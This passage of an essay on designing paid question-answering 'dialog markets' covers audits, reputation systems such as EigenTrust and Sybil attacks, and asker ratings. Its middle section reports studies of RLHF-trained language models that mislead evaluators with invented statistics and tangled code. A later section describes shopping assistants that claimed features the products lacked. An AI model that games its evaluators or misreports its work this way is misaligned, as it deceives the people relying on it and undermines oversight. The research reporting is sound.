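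In a dialog market, the attacker could make money directly by voting in a pattern on notes that are sure to earn high rewards, then using the same pattern on worthless notes of their own. The audit correction would remove the profit if the deposits were large enough. It would also protect rivals' average earnings, since these equal r whatever the prediction. But an attacker who pushed the prediction for a rival's $2 note down to zero would make the rival's steady income depend on chance again.

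Even without an attacker, the model has to predict judgments that may be inconsistent, since moderators on the same team disagree. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that predicts which cases moderators will disagree on and sends those to a panel. Moderators who tried it expected it to reveal disagreements they had been missing, and thought it could keep new colleagues from making controversial rulings alone. A dialog market could focus its deep evaluations on contributions that judges are likely to disagree about, as long as every other contribution kept some chance of an audit.

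### Putting a price on one note

An evaluator with an hour to spend still has to assign a sum of money to a note. Ought's comparison questions, described earlier, can help because a statistical model combines the replies.

Suppose an evaluator says that the eye-surgery dialog was worth $100, that the branch on night driving supplied 30% of its value, and that one of the two notes in that branch helped twice as much as the other. The notes are then worth $20 and $10, although she never named either price. If she later says that the better note helped less than another note priced at $15, her replies conflict, and the model's estimates have to be a compromise between them, with more uncertainty. She can also be shown the inferred price and say whether it seems too high, too low or about right.

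Extra questions are worth the time because an audit multiplies the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose her verdicts on the $2 note are right on average but typically miss by $1 in either direction. At an audit rate of 5%, the corrected rule multiplies each miss by twenty, which raises the standard deviation of the payment from $2.18 to about $5.

For harder cases, Ought proposed opening the second dialog described earlier, with the question "How much should we pay for this contribution?" Random audits limit the number of these pricing dialogs. A dialog with 40 notes and a 5% audit rate leads to two pricing dialogs on average. If each pricing dialog contains ten notes, those two lead to one more on average, then half of one, and so on, for a total of about four. If each contained 20 notes or more, the average number of new dialogs would not shrink from one round to the next.

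The pricing dialogs would also produce training data for the reward predictor. But a note's author benefits from a high price and may argue for one in the dialog that sets it. A mistaken final verdict affects every payment that depends on it.

### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Random mistakes in verdicts average out over many payments, but neither the lottery nor the correction can remove a consistent mistake. Suppose evaluators award $2 to an answer they approve and nothing to one they reject. A wrong answer that they approve 65% of the time earns $1.30 on average, whatever the audit rate.

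The 65% figure comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is similar to Ought's reward prediction. Developers collect people's ratings of a language model's answers, train a second program to predict those ratings, and train the language model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained this way would also fool real people.

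In one test, 35 people hired through a freelancing site had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. They could read the passage and the model's argument for one answer. In another test, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

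After training, evaluators approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the passage test and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more convincing statistics and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests evaluators thought to run. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

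*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) raises serious doubts about how the models came to behave this way. In the code behind the passage test, the program that predicted ratings had no access to the passage, and the language model received a version cut so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, it lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave both programs the full passage and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the tendency to exploit the predictor disappeared. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strong the evidence is.

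The original experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training produces misleading models. But a dialog market could easily recreate the faulty setup. Ought expected its predictor to rely mostly on author identity and other people's votes, so it would also set rewards without access to the facts. If contributors can't find the right answer and the predictor can't recognize it, contributors can improve little besides their persuasiveness. The critics' results suggest giving the source material to both the contributors and the predictor.

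Three minutes was evidently too little time for the human evaluators to judge a passage of several thousand words. Even before the training that the critics faulted, evaluators in the passage tests were wrong in 41% to 43% of cases, when guessing would have been wrong in 50%. Panels of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which someone short of time receives more documents than they can review, all generated to support one answer. A contributor could do the same to a workspace by attaching forty papers.

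Experience doesn't necessarily make evaluators more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five puzzles about science, logic and probability with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they never learned the answers, the unreliable model still persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, which was not a clear difference.

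A designer's evaluator is usually in the second position, because nobody can tell her what the right verdict was. The experiment used puzzles on which people do about as well as they would by guessing, and an expert judging her own subject might notice a bad adviser sooner. Still, designers would be wise to include some cases with known answers and tell evaluators how they did. For example, an ophthalmologist could judge past advice on questions that later trials have settled.

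Training judges to recognize persuasive tactics might also help. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a test with 2,000 false claims about recent events. Knowledge of persuasion strategies helped a language model write more believable claims, but briefing the evaluators on the same strategies more than cancelled the gain. The evaluators were simulated people, so the result applies to a market that uses programs as judges and only suggests what might work for human judges.

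Some facts about a contribution don't appear in its text. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read transcripts and tried to tell whether AI systems had followed instructions about how to work or had only claimed to. By majority vote, they recognized none of the 15 cases of real compliance, and their agreement with each other scored 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study is small, and its designers made the task difficult on purpose. But an evaluator who reads "I checked this rate against the original trial" faces the same problem. She would do better to open the trial herself, which again takes time.

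### When an appointed evaluator is enough

With a fixed budget, the designer has to choose between many quick verdicts and a few slow ones. The $31 that pays for 25 five-minute reviews of Wikipedia edits would also pay for five 25-minute reviews. The audit rate would then fall from 5% to 1%, and under the lottery the standard deviation of the payment for a $2 note would rise from $8.72 to about $19.90. The slower reviews are probably still the better choice where contributors have learned to produce plausible mistakes, because luck averages out over many payments and consistent errors in the verdicts don't.

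Contributors also mustn't be able to predict the audits. If the designer never audits short notes, nobody has a reason to make them accurate. The designer can audit some types of contribution more often than others, dividing each payment by the audit probability for its type, but no type can have a probability of zero. The designer should draw the audits after the contributor has finished, and keep the evaluator's identity secret until the verdict is in. At an audit rate of 5%, bribing or flattering an evaluator into adding $1 to a verdict brings the contributor $20, compared with $1 if every contribution were judged.

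The same multiplication gives the designer a reason to want low rewards. A company that keeps unspent pledges gains $20 each time its evaluator takes $1 off an audited reward. Paying evaluators a flat fee doesn't solve this if the company can replace the generous ones. Returning unspent money to askers or carrying it over to other questions would be safer, because the company would then gain nothing from a low evaluation.

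Even a competent and honest evaluator can have different priorities from the asker. Two ophthalmologists might agree about the chance of seeing halos around lights after surgery but disagree about how much a night driver should mind. If one of them sets the rewards, contributors will learn to write for that person's attitude to risk. Askers can accept this when the designer publishes the standard in advance and they agree with it, as people do when they choose a forum for its moderator. Christiano hoped that virtual moderation would eventually give each reader a view of the discussion fitted to that reader's preferences. A market that fitted payments to each asker's preferences would rely more on the asker's judgment than on the designer's.

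Competent evaluators are easiest to find when the questions stay within one field. A market that takes only questions about eye surgery can hire two or three ophthalmologists, test them on settled cases, and give them an hour for each verdict. An app that also takes questions about careers, mortgages and loneliness needs a suitable evaluator for every subject, and its designer has to recognize expertise in unfamiliar subjects.

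## Participants trusted on a topic, and those they trust

A designer who can't recognize a good judge of mortgage advice may know one person who can. The designer could appoint that person and let her name others whose judgment she trusts. Those people would name others in turn, and the market would soon have many judges whom the designer has never met. Each judge would put a price on a note, and the system would pay an average of the prices, weighted toward the judges who had received more trust.

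The weights are based on transitive trust. If Ann trusts Ben's judgment and Ben trusts Carla's, Ann gives Carla some weight without checking her work. This can save a lot of time, because an opinion about a person stays useful longer than an opinion about a note. Ann might spend an hour checking ten of Ben's old verdicts and then rely on him for hundreds of new ones.

### How trust spreads from one person

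EigenTrust is a well-known way to calculate such weights. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina described it in 2003 in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where people download files from strangers' computers and some of those files are fake.

In a dialog market, participants would rate each other's verdicts instead of files. Suppose the number of Ben's verdicts that Ann found good exceeds the number she found bad by eight, and for Carla the difference is two. EigenTrust divides each difference by the total, so Ann trusts Ben 0.8 and Carla 0.2. In general, if s_ij is the number of person j's verdicts that person i found good, minus the number that i found bad, then i's trust in j is

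c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0).

The division stops people from gaining influence by handing out thousands of good ratings. But negative differences count as zero, so a judge with a terrible record looks the same as one nobody has rated.

The weights then satisfy

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

Here t is the list of everyone's weights, which add up to 1. C is the table of ratings c_ij, with a row for each rater and a column for each person rated. Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so Cᵀt adds up the ratings each person receives, each multiplied by the rater's weight. The list p shows how the designer divides the initial trust among a few chosen people, the seeds. With a single seed, p is 1 for that person and 0 for everybody else. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the total weight that goes straight to the seeds in each round.

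Everyone's weight depends on other people's weights, so a computer starts with all the weight on the seeds and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the weights settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 computers, this took fewer than ten rounds.

Suppose Ann is the only seed and a is 0.2. Ann trusts Ben 0.8 and Carla 0.2, Ben trusts only Carla, and Carla trusts only Ann. After one round, Ann has 0.20, Ben 0.64 and Carla 0.16. The final weights solve three equations:

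- Ann = 0.2 + 0.8 × Carla
- Ben = 0.8 × 0.8 × Ann
- Carla = 0.8 × (0.2 × Ann + Ben)

Ann ends up with a weight of about 0.43, Ben with 0.28 and Carla with 0.29. Carla has slightly more weight than Ben, even though Ann trusts Ben four times as much as she trusts Carla, because Ben gives all his trust to Carla.

Kamvar and colleagues explain the calculation by picturing a visitor who wanders from person to person looking for good judges. She starts with Ann. At each step she returns to Ann with probability 0.2, and otherwise she moves to someone the current person trusts, chosen at random in proportion to the ratings. A person's weight is the share of time the visitor spends with them.

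The value of a therefore controls how far trust extends along a chain of ratings. At 0.2, there is a 41% chance that the visitor has followed at least four ratings since her last restart, compared with 6% at 0.5. Long chains are risky because mistakes add up. If each rating leads to a good judge nine times in ten, and only good judges can recognize others, a chain of four ratings ends at a good judge about 66% of the time.

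### What a thousand fake accounts can do

Now suppose Carla tries to gain more influence through a Sybil attack, in which one person uses many fake accounts. She withdraws her trust from Ann, opens a thousand fake accounts, and trusts only those accounts, which trust only her.

Carla and her fakes now hold about 0.67 of the weight, whether she has one fake or a million. Starting from Ann, the visitor has a 16% chance of going straight to Carla before the next restart and a 51.2% chance of getting there through Ben. Once the visitor reaches Carla, she stays among Carla's accounts until she restarts, so she spends 67.2% of her time in the group. Adding fakes changes how the visitor divides her time within the group, but it doesn't make her more likely to enter or slower to leave.

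But Carla has still more than doubled the weight she controls, because she no longer passes any of it back to Ann. A rule against rating oneself would not help, since a single fake account is enough. Raising a does help:

| Share of the weight | a = 0.2, Carla honest | a = 0.2, Carla with fakes | a = 0.5, Carla honest | a = 0.5, Carla with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
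| Ben | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Carla and any fakes | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

With a at 0.5, Carla's trick brings her to 0.30 instead of 0.67, but more of the judging falls to Ann.

Suppose Carla secretly wrote a note herself. Ann prices it at $3, Ben at $2 and Carla at $10. When a is 0.2, the weighted average is $4.76 with Carla's honest weight and $7.58 with her fake accounts. A market could instead pay the weighted median, the price at which half the weight lies on either side. The median would be $3 with Carla's honest weight, but it would rise to $10 once her accounts held more than half of the total weight.

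Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated networks of roughly a hundred computers. When 40% of the computers worked together to spread fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Even with no attackers, 5% of downloads were faulty because honest users made mistakes. The seeds were essential because, without them, the attackers greatly raised their own scores by trusting each other.

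A Sybil attack did work against another part of the system. The system sent 10% of downloads to computers with no reputation, to give newcomers a chance. An attacker could fill this group with thousands of new identities, drop each one after it delivered a fake, and leave honest newcomers almost no chance of being picked. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making each new account solve a puzzle only a person could solve. A dialog market can't do that if it wants bots to contribute, so it would have to use fees or verified identities, as Christiano suggested for forums.

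The designer must also choose the seeds well. If two seeds share the initial trust equally and one of them trusts only her own fakes, her group holds at least half of the weight, whatever the value of a. With ten seeds, her group would hold at least a tenth. Kamvar and colleagues recommended choosing very few seeds, perhaps the network's own designers, to reduce the risk of including an attacker. But a small group is less likely to include someone who knows about mortgages.

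### Good answers and good judgment

EigenTrust assumes that people who supply genuine files also give honest ratings. Kamvar and colleagues simulated attackers who exploited this assumption. One group, the "spies", supplied only genuine files and gave all the trust they earned to partners who supplied only fakes. Together they needed about 400 genuine uploads to spread 5,000 fakes. When all the attackers mixed genuine files with fakes, they needed more than 1,000. The spies could also continue indefinitely, because they never supplied a fake and so gave nobody a reason to lower their ratings.

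In a dialog market, this could happen without any conspiracy. A surgeon might write excellent notes on complication rates and recommend his old classmates as judges out of loyalty. His record is a much better reason to trust his next note than to trust his classmates, because writing good answers and choosing good judges are different skills. Trust in him should extend to the judges he recommends only if he has a record of choosing good ones.

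A market could therefore keep two tables. C would hold ratings of how well people choose judges, and the system would use it to calculate t as before. D would hold ratings of how well people judge notes. In a final step, each person's weight would go to the people whose verdicts they trust, giving judging weights of w = Dᵀt. An optometrist who appeared only in D could price notes but couldn't appoint other judges. The spies could no longer gain influence over appointments by supplying good files. They would first have to recommend good judges, which helps the market.

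This takes more work, though. To find out whether Ben chooses judges well, Ann has to examine the verdicts of the people he chose, and she may need to see many verdicts before she can tell skill from luck.

### A separate record for each topic

An optometrist with an excellent record on eye questions should have little say over mortgages. The simplest solution is a table of ratings C_k and a list of seeds p_k for each topic k, which give a separate list of weights:

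t_k = (1 − a)C_kᵀt_k + ap_k.

Topic-sensitive PageRank, which Taher Haveliwala published in 2002, is an alternative that takes less work. PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them, also uses a wandering visitor, who follows links and sometimes restarts at another page. Haveliwala kept a single table of links for all topics and changed only the pages where the visitor restarts. A dialog market could use one table of ratings in the same way, restarting at an ophthalmologist for eye questions and at a mortgage adviser for loans. But if the ophthalmologist has also rated her accountant highly, the accountant would gain influence on eye questions.

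Separate tables prevent this, but each has fewer ratings. In *Who Is Authoritative?*, Paul, Hong and Chi (2012) studied the question-and-answer site Quora, where 3,917 users cast 49,327 votes in 23 days. Answerers got about five votes on average, but the median was one, because a few people got a great many. With so few votes per person, separating them by topic leaves most people with no record in most topics.

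Lin and Shen, in *TrustQ*, propose filling the gaps with scores from related topics. Their system keeps a score for each broad category, such as sports, and each narrower theme, such as soccer. It combines a user's own ratings of a person with other people's, and gives less weight to ratings from the person's friends. A rating from a friend whose closeness is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 gets 19% of the usual weight. If none of a user's contacts has a score for a theme, the system estimates one from their scores in the category and its other themes.

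Lin and Shen tested this in a simulation of 10,000 users, with social links and topics taken from the site Yahoo! Answers. Compared with a single score for each user, category scores raised average answer quality by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unanswered questions counted as zero, and TrustQ got more questions answered, so part of this small gain may have come from more answers rather than better ones. Askers in the simulation rated answers exactly according to the expertise assigned to each user. The simulation therefore tested whether category scores can find experts when askers always recognize good answers, which a dialog market can't assume. The system also started with ratings from 20,000 practice questions, or about 135 for each of 148 themes, which a small market might take years to collect.

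People can also disagree about where a topic ends. A note comparing the cost of eye surgery with ten years of spending on glasses belongs partly to eye care and partly to personal finance. Suppose an optometrist has a weight of 0.30 on eye care and 0.02 on finance, while an accountant has 0.01 and 0.40. If the system labels the note half eye care and half finance, the accountant has more say, by 0.205 to 0.16. If it labels the note 80% eye care, the optometrist leads by 0.244 to 0.088. Whoever labels the note can therefore decide who judges it. In TrustQ the asker chooses the label. A contributor who could choose it would have a reason to pick the topic with the most generous judges. A market could let the seeds of both topics settle disputed labels, but this would take up some of the time that relying on trusted judges is supposed to save.

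### What the theorems allow

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation system can be sybilproof. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, with nobody treated as special. It is sybilproof if nobody can gain by adding fake accounts. An attacker could build a fake copy of the entire network, with the same ratings among the fake accounts. The most trusted person would then have a double, and a symmetric system would have to give the double the same score.

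The solution is to measure trust starting from a particular person. For example, a system could multiply the ratings along each path from Ann and keep the highest result. Carla would score 0.8, through Ben, and her fake accounts could not improve the path that leads to her. But each fake account could also score 0.8, so Carla would still gain extra influence in a market that added up their votes. The market would have to limit the total influence that passes through Carla as well as the score of each account.

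In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman also considers fully personal reputations necessary for a sybilproof system. This requirement is less of a problem for a dialog market than for most websites, because each dialog has one asker and the calculation could start from people she trusts. But if she knows no one with relevant expertise, she has to use the designer's seeds.

A good starting point still leaves difficult choices about how to combine opinions. Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008), in *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, studied networks in which some people have voted for or against something and the others want a recommendation. They listed five reasonable requirements:

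- Names don't matter, and the system treats votes for and against alike.
- If the recommendation is neutral and the person starts to trust one more supporter, it becomes positive.
- People whom the person can't reach through a chain of trust don't affect the recommendation, and neither does whom a voter trusts.
- If everyone that a non-voter trusts votes in favor, treating the non-voter as another supporter doesn't change anyone else's recommendation.
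- If the system ranks group X above group Y for some person, and Y above group Z, it also ranks X above Z. One group ranks above another if its view prevails when they disagree and nobody else votes.

Andersen and colleagues proved that no system can meet all five, although some system can meet any four. A small example of theirs suggests why. An asker trusts Una, Vera and Will equally. Una trusts Vera, Vera trusts Will, and Will trusts Una. When two of them disagree and the third has no opinion, the third follows the person they trust. If Una and Vera disagree, Will follows Una, and she wins two to one. In the same way, Vera beats Will and Will beats Una, so the asker has no consistent order of trust.

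They therefore replaced the requirement of a consistent order with two others. One lets the system replace a person's trust in a non-voter with trust in the people the non-voter trusts, as long as the total stays the same. The other makes the result depend only on how each person's trust is divided, not on its total amount. Exactly one system satisfies the new set of requirements. It simulates a visitor who moves at random from each person to someone that person trusts, as in EigenTrust, but who stops at the first person who has voted. The system recommends whichever vote the visitor is more likely to reach.

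That small change defeats Carla's trick. Suppose Ann hasn't read a note, Ben thinks it useless and Carla thinks it useful. Under EigenTrust, with a = 0.2, Carla outweighs Ben by 0.29 to 0.28 without her fakes and by 0.67 to 0.13 with them. Under the stopping rule, the visitor meets Ben first with probability 0.8 and Carla first with probability 0.2, so Ben's view prevails. Carla's fakes don't change these odds, because a visitor who meets her stops there and never reaches them.

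Andersen and colleagues proved that, under this rule, a group that wants a positive recommendation can't do better than having all its members vote in favor, even if it can invent people and ratings. They assumed that the group can't change honest people's ratings. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the recommendation is correct, since honest people may trust poor judges. The rule also lets a voter with a weak opinion block the opinion of a better-informed person he trusts. A dialog market that paid for every verdict would give people a reason to vote when they ought to defer.

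### Learning whom to trust from results

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) drops the assumption that honest users already know whom to trust. In Christiano's model, users repeatedly receive offers to interact with something, such as a seller or a web page, and get a payoff between −1 and 1 for each offer they accept. When everyone is honest, his system does almost as well as the ideal, in which users share their results and quickly learn which offers to accept. He proved that adding malicious users does very little damage, even if they form a large majority.

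Christiano's dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, starts from the same branch of learning theory as his defense of virtual moderation. It points out that ordinary learning methods give honest users almost no guarantees if other users supply manipulative data.

The guarantee depends on honest users finding out their payoffs. Someone who asks for a restaurant recommendation knows by the end of the evening whether it was good, but the woman deciding on eye surgery may have the operation once and wait years for the full result. Christiano's system needs only a fixed number of interactions per user, but she may never ask a second medical question. The system also helps users decide what to accept, which is easier than dividing $100 among the people who helped.

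Honest users also have to help find bad offers. In the discussion of his plan for virtual moderation, Christiano roughly estimated that if a tenth of users were honest, each honest user might have to deal with about ten bad responses. Charging for accounts would raise the share of honest users.

Such precautions matter more when participants can be programs. One developer can run a thousand copies of a language model under different names. If the copies rate each other highly, a trust calculation will count a thousand endorsements, even if nobody intended to deceive. A market could treat each developer's bots as a single participant when it calculates trust. The simulated attackers in the EigenTrust experiments followed fixed strategies, so those experiments are little help in predicting how well language models would choose judges.

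### Trust on real websites

Several websites have used parts of this approach. Advogato, an online community for free-software developers, calculated trust from a seed of trusted accounts. Epinions, a site for product reviews, had a web of trust among its users. It is encouraging that such systems could run in public, but this isn't evidence that they gave influence to the best judges.

Paul and colleagues interviewed ten active users of Quora, whose founders had recruited good contributors at the start. Users decided whom to trust by looking at each other's real names, short biographies and past answers. One was impressed that a former member of Singapore's bomb squad had answered a question about bombs, and another that the mayor of Palo Alto had explained why the city hall was so big. The mayor is probably well informed, but may also want to defend the building. People with first-hand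 knowledge of a topic often have a personal stake in it too, as an eye surgeon does.

One user said she followed people who were "voting up stuff that I would have voted up too". This may be a sensible way to find interesting reading, but choosing judges this way rewards agreement, so someone with a mistaken view could build a network of people who share it. Another user took special care when answering questions from people he wanted to impress. Paul and colleagues also found that popular users could attract votes for answers that weren't the best. The study included only ten interviews, so it can't show how common any of this was. But a market that paid people according to their reputation would probably encourage more of it.

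Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, gives users more moderating powers as they earn points (reputation or karma). A reader of Christiano's moderation proposal liked this because no single person has to do much of the work. But the reader, who had a high score on the mathematics site MathOverflow, complained that high-scoring users there, himself included, had become too quick to close "soft" questions that didn't ask for technical results, arguably making the site less interesting. He thought that giving power to the people best at collecting votes leaves it unclear what the site will end up rewarding.

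This is one user's opinion, and another reader pointed out that Stack Exchange has clear rules about what belongs on its sites. But the mechanism is plausible. If technical answers earn the most points, their writers gain the power to close other kinds of questions. Newcomers who prefer those questions leave, and the next group of powerful users is even more technical. In a dialog market for career advice, judges who like salary statistics might slowly stop paying for questions about what the asker enjoys.

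Christiano preferred to give a trusted moderator the final say, as in virtual moderation. Slashdot, whose ratings Lampe and Resnick studied, tried to limit the power of individual voters. Another reader recalled that in 1999 the site assigned people to rate comments only occasionally, rather like jury duty, and compared moderators with one another. Comparing moderators is a step towards rating people on their judgment instead of their popularity.

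### When trusted participants are good enough

This source works best where the designer can find a few honest experts who know one another's work, and where some of their judgments can later be checked. Ophthalmology fits fairly well, because its specialists can read each other's reasoning and later trials settle some of their disagreements. Career coaching fits less well, because a coach may have many satisfied clients and still not know whether those clients would have done better in another job.

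Even in a suitable field, the market shouldn't let a judge decide a large payment just because they have a good record on small questions. Kamvar and colleagues admitted that EigenTrust can't stop someone who sends out a virus once in every hundred files. Similarly, a judge could price 99 notes worth $2 each honestly and then award $500 to a friend's worthless note. The judge would be right 99% of the time, but about 72% of the money would go to the friend. Limiting how much any one judge can award, and requiring a deep evaluation for larger sums, would make this less profitable.

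Shared interests within a profession are harder to deal with. If Ann is an eye surgeon who mostly trusts other eye surgeons, nearly everyone who receives weight earns a living from operations. They may all be honest and still overestimate the benefits of surgery. Raising *a* or banning fake accounts wouldn't correct this. The designer could choose additional seeds, such as an optometrist and a researcher who doesn't operate, and look closely at notes the three groups disagree on.

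## Ratings by the person who asked

The woman with the glasses earns nothing from eye operations, so she has no professional reason to favor surgery. She also knows how much a month of blurry vision would interfere with her work, and whether she wanted a full analysis or just permission to stop thinking about it. A hired ophthalmologist or a trusted optometrist could only guess at these things, and may admire a note that answers a question the woman never had. After she makes her choice, she also knows best how it turned out.

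But she asked because she didn't know the answer, so her rating is a weak check on claims about complication rates.

How much this matters depends on the answer. Askers can check some answers right away. Someone who has forgotten the title of a film usually recognizes it when she hears it, and someone who wants a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and look at the total. She can check other answers, such as a recipe, only after using them. There are also answers she can never check once she has followed them, such as advice not to have an operation. A single dialog can contain all three kinds, so how well the same asker can judge may vary widely from note to note.

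### Before and after the result

The timing of a rating matters a lot when the asker has to act on an answer before she can judge it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to advise shoppers. A larger language model played the shoppers during training. The assistant could see each product's features and price, but the shopper had to ask about them. One version of the assistant learned from ratings shoppers gave at the end of the chat, and the other learned from ratings they gave after a simulation showed them whether their purchase met their needs.

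The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. Each participant received a product requirement, such as 8K resolution. They questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it, and everyone rated the service again.

| What the assistant learned from | Rating at once | Rating after the result | Regret rate |
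|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings at the end of the chat | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated result | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A market that paid on the first rating would have paid the two assistants almost the same. But the first assistant's customers scored −0.16 on average, against 0.43 for the second's, on a scale where −1 is a product that fails the requirement, 0 is no purchase and 1 is the cheapest suitable product. On average, the first assistant's customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training on immediate ratings had taught assistants like the first to claim features that the products lacked.

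The experiment shows that an early rating can be badly wrong, but not that a late one would be right about a question like eye surgery. It took place in one session, and the participants were checking a definite requirement that somebody had given them. An asker who looks back after six months has seen more of the consequences, but she may have forgotten which note persuaded her, and her result also depends on luck.

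A market can't easily make contributors wait years for their money, but it could simulate the outcome. Before the woman rates the dialog, a program could describe a plausible year after the operation, including a drive home at night. Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the contributor can't influence it. A contributor then gains nothing by being too optimistic, because the woman's rating depends on the program's description. But whoever builds the program decides how often it describes a complication, and would therefore determine much of her rating.

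### Stars and tips at Google Answers

Google Answers, which ran from 2002 to 2006, is the closest thing to a dialog market with a long public record. An asker offered between $2 and $200 for an answer, and a researcher Google had selected could take the question and keep 75% of the price. The asker could then rate the answer from one to five stars and add a tip. She could also ask for a refund, but Google's staff decided whether the answer was bad enough to justify one.

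Edelman (2004), in *Earnings and Ratings at Google Answers*, analyzed more than 40,000 questions and answers from the site and found that fewer than 3% of the rated answers scored below 4 stars. The answers may have been good, since Google had screened the researchers who wrote them. Still, ratings this uniform would be of little use for dividing a pledge, because paying by the star would give nearly everybody the same amount. Rafaeli, Raban and Ravid also found that 37% of answered questions never received a rating.

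Askers seem to have slightly preferred longer answers. Edelman found that an extra 1,000 characters was associated with about 12 cents more in tips and raised the chance of at least four stars by 0.08%. Researchers with more experience wrote longer answers, included more links, and got better ratings. They hadn't received higher ratings from the start, so Edelman concluded that they had learned on the job. Asker ratings alone can't show whether these researchers had learned to answer better or only to please askers.

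Chen, Ho and Kim (2008), in *Knowledge Market Design*, used judges other than the askers. They took 100 real questions that people had sent to the Internet Public Library, a free reference service, and posted them on Google Answers under a new username each time. They offered $20, $30, or $20 with the promise of a $10 tip. They obtained 75 usable answers and added 125 from the site's archive. Graduate students trained in library reference work then rated all 200 answers, eight students to each, without seeing the price or the answerer's reputation.

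Across the 200 answers, each extra dollar in price was associated with about 13 more words but no measurable improvement in quality. Promising a tip didn't improve quality either. The link between price and length is less certain, because the 75 experimental answers taken alone did not show it. In the archive, people may have offered more for questions that needed long answers.

A similar experiment by Harper and colleagues found that higher prices did bring better answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that Harper's raters, who were undergraduates studying English, mistook effort for quality. Another possible explanation is that the raters judged each paid answer together with the free comments below it. Neither explanation has been tested directly, so it remains unclear whether higher prices bring better answers on such sites.

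Reputation predicted the quality of answers better than price did. Researchers with a higher average star rating wrote answers that the trained raters preferred, both in the experiment and in the combined sample, though the archive answers alone gave no clear result. This counts in favor of askers as judges, because they had given the stars. Five stars from one asker are weak evidence that an answer is good, but an average over many askers seems to help identify people who answer well.

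Chen and colleagues also compared the two groups of judges directly on the archive answers. The trained raters were stricter, giving about 0.85 points for each point from the asker, so an asker's 5 corresponded to roughly a 4.2. This is evidence that askers rate generously, but only weak evidence about whether the two groups would rank answers in the same order, since askers put nearly everything at the top of the scale.

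On Yahoo! Answers, where anyone could reply and the asker chose the best answer, Adamic and colleagues predicted the choice with about 62% accuracy from the length of the answers alone. Answerers' past success predicted the choice better in technical categories such as programming than in categories such as marriage, possibly because an asker can run code to see whether it works, while marriage advice is harder to check and depends more on taste.

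### Waiting to give the best answer

When the asker picks a single winner, contributors have a reason to consider when to answer. *Designing Incentives for Online Question and Answer Forums* (Jain, Chen and Parkes, 2009) analyzed the rule that Yahoo! Answers used.

Suppose three people each know one useful fact. Each can answer now or wait for a second and final round, and the best answer wins $100. Anyone who waits can copy the facts already posted and add their own, so a second-round answer always beats a first-round one. People who answer in the same round have equal chances. The asker closes the question as soon as she is satisfied. Nobody else knows how much it will take to satisfy her, and every level from zero up to the value of all three facts is equally likely.

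Facts are complements if each one makes the next more valuable. For example, a note that the woman drives at night and a note about halos around lights are worth more together than separately. Suppose the first fact she receives is worth 10 points to her, the second 20 and the third 30, for a total of 60. If all three people answer at once, each earns $33 on average. If one of them waits, the other two facts are worth 30 of the 60 points, so half the time she isn't satisfied yet and the person who waited wins alone. Waiting therefore earns $50 on average. Once everyone is waiting, nobody wants to go first, because a single fact satisfies her only one time in six and would earn $17 on average.

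Facts are substitutes if each one makes the next less valuable, as with three estimates of the same complication rate. Suppose the first fact given is worth 30 points, the second 20 and the third 10. Someone who answers first while the others wait wins half the time, and someone who waits while the others answer wins one time in six, so everyone answers immediately.

Jain and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of contributors. The only stable outcome is for everybody to wait until the last round with complements and to answer in the first round with substitutes. The best-answer rule therefore works well for a lunch recommendation but badly for the kind of problem dialog markets are for, where people have to piece the answer together.

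Two other rules spread the money more widely. Under approval voting, the asker rewards several of the latest answers equally. If two people get $50 each in the example with complements, waiting earns $25 on average, so answering at once becomes stable. But waiting remains stable too, and it becomes stable in the example with substitutes, where it wasn't before. Approval voting may also need many winners. With 50 contributors and each fact worth twice the one before, about half the contributors would have to win.

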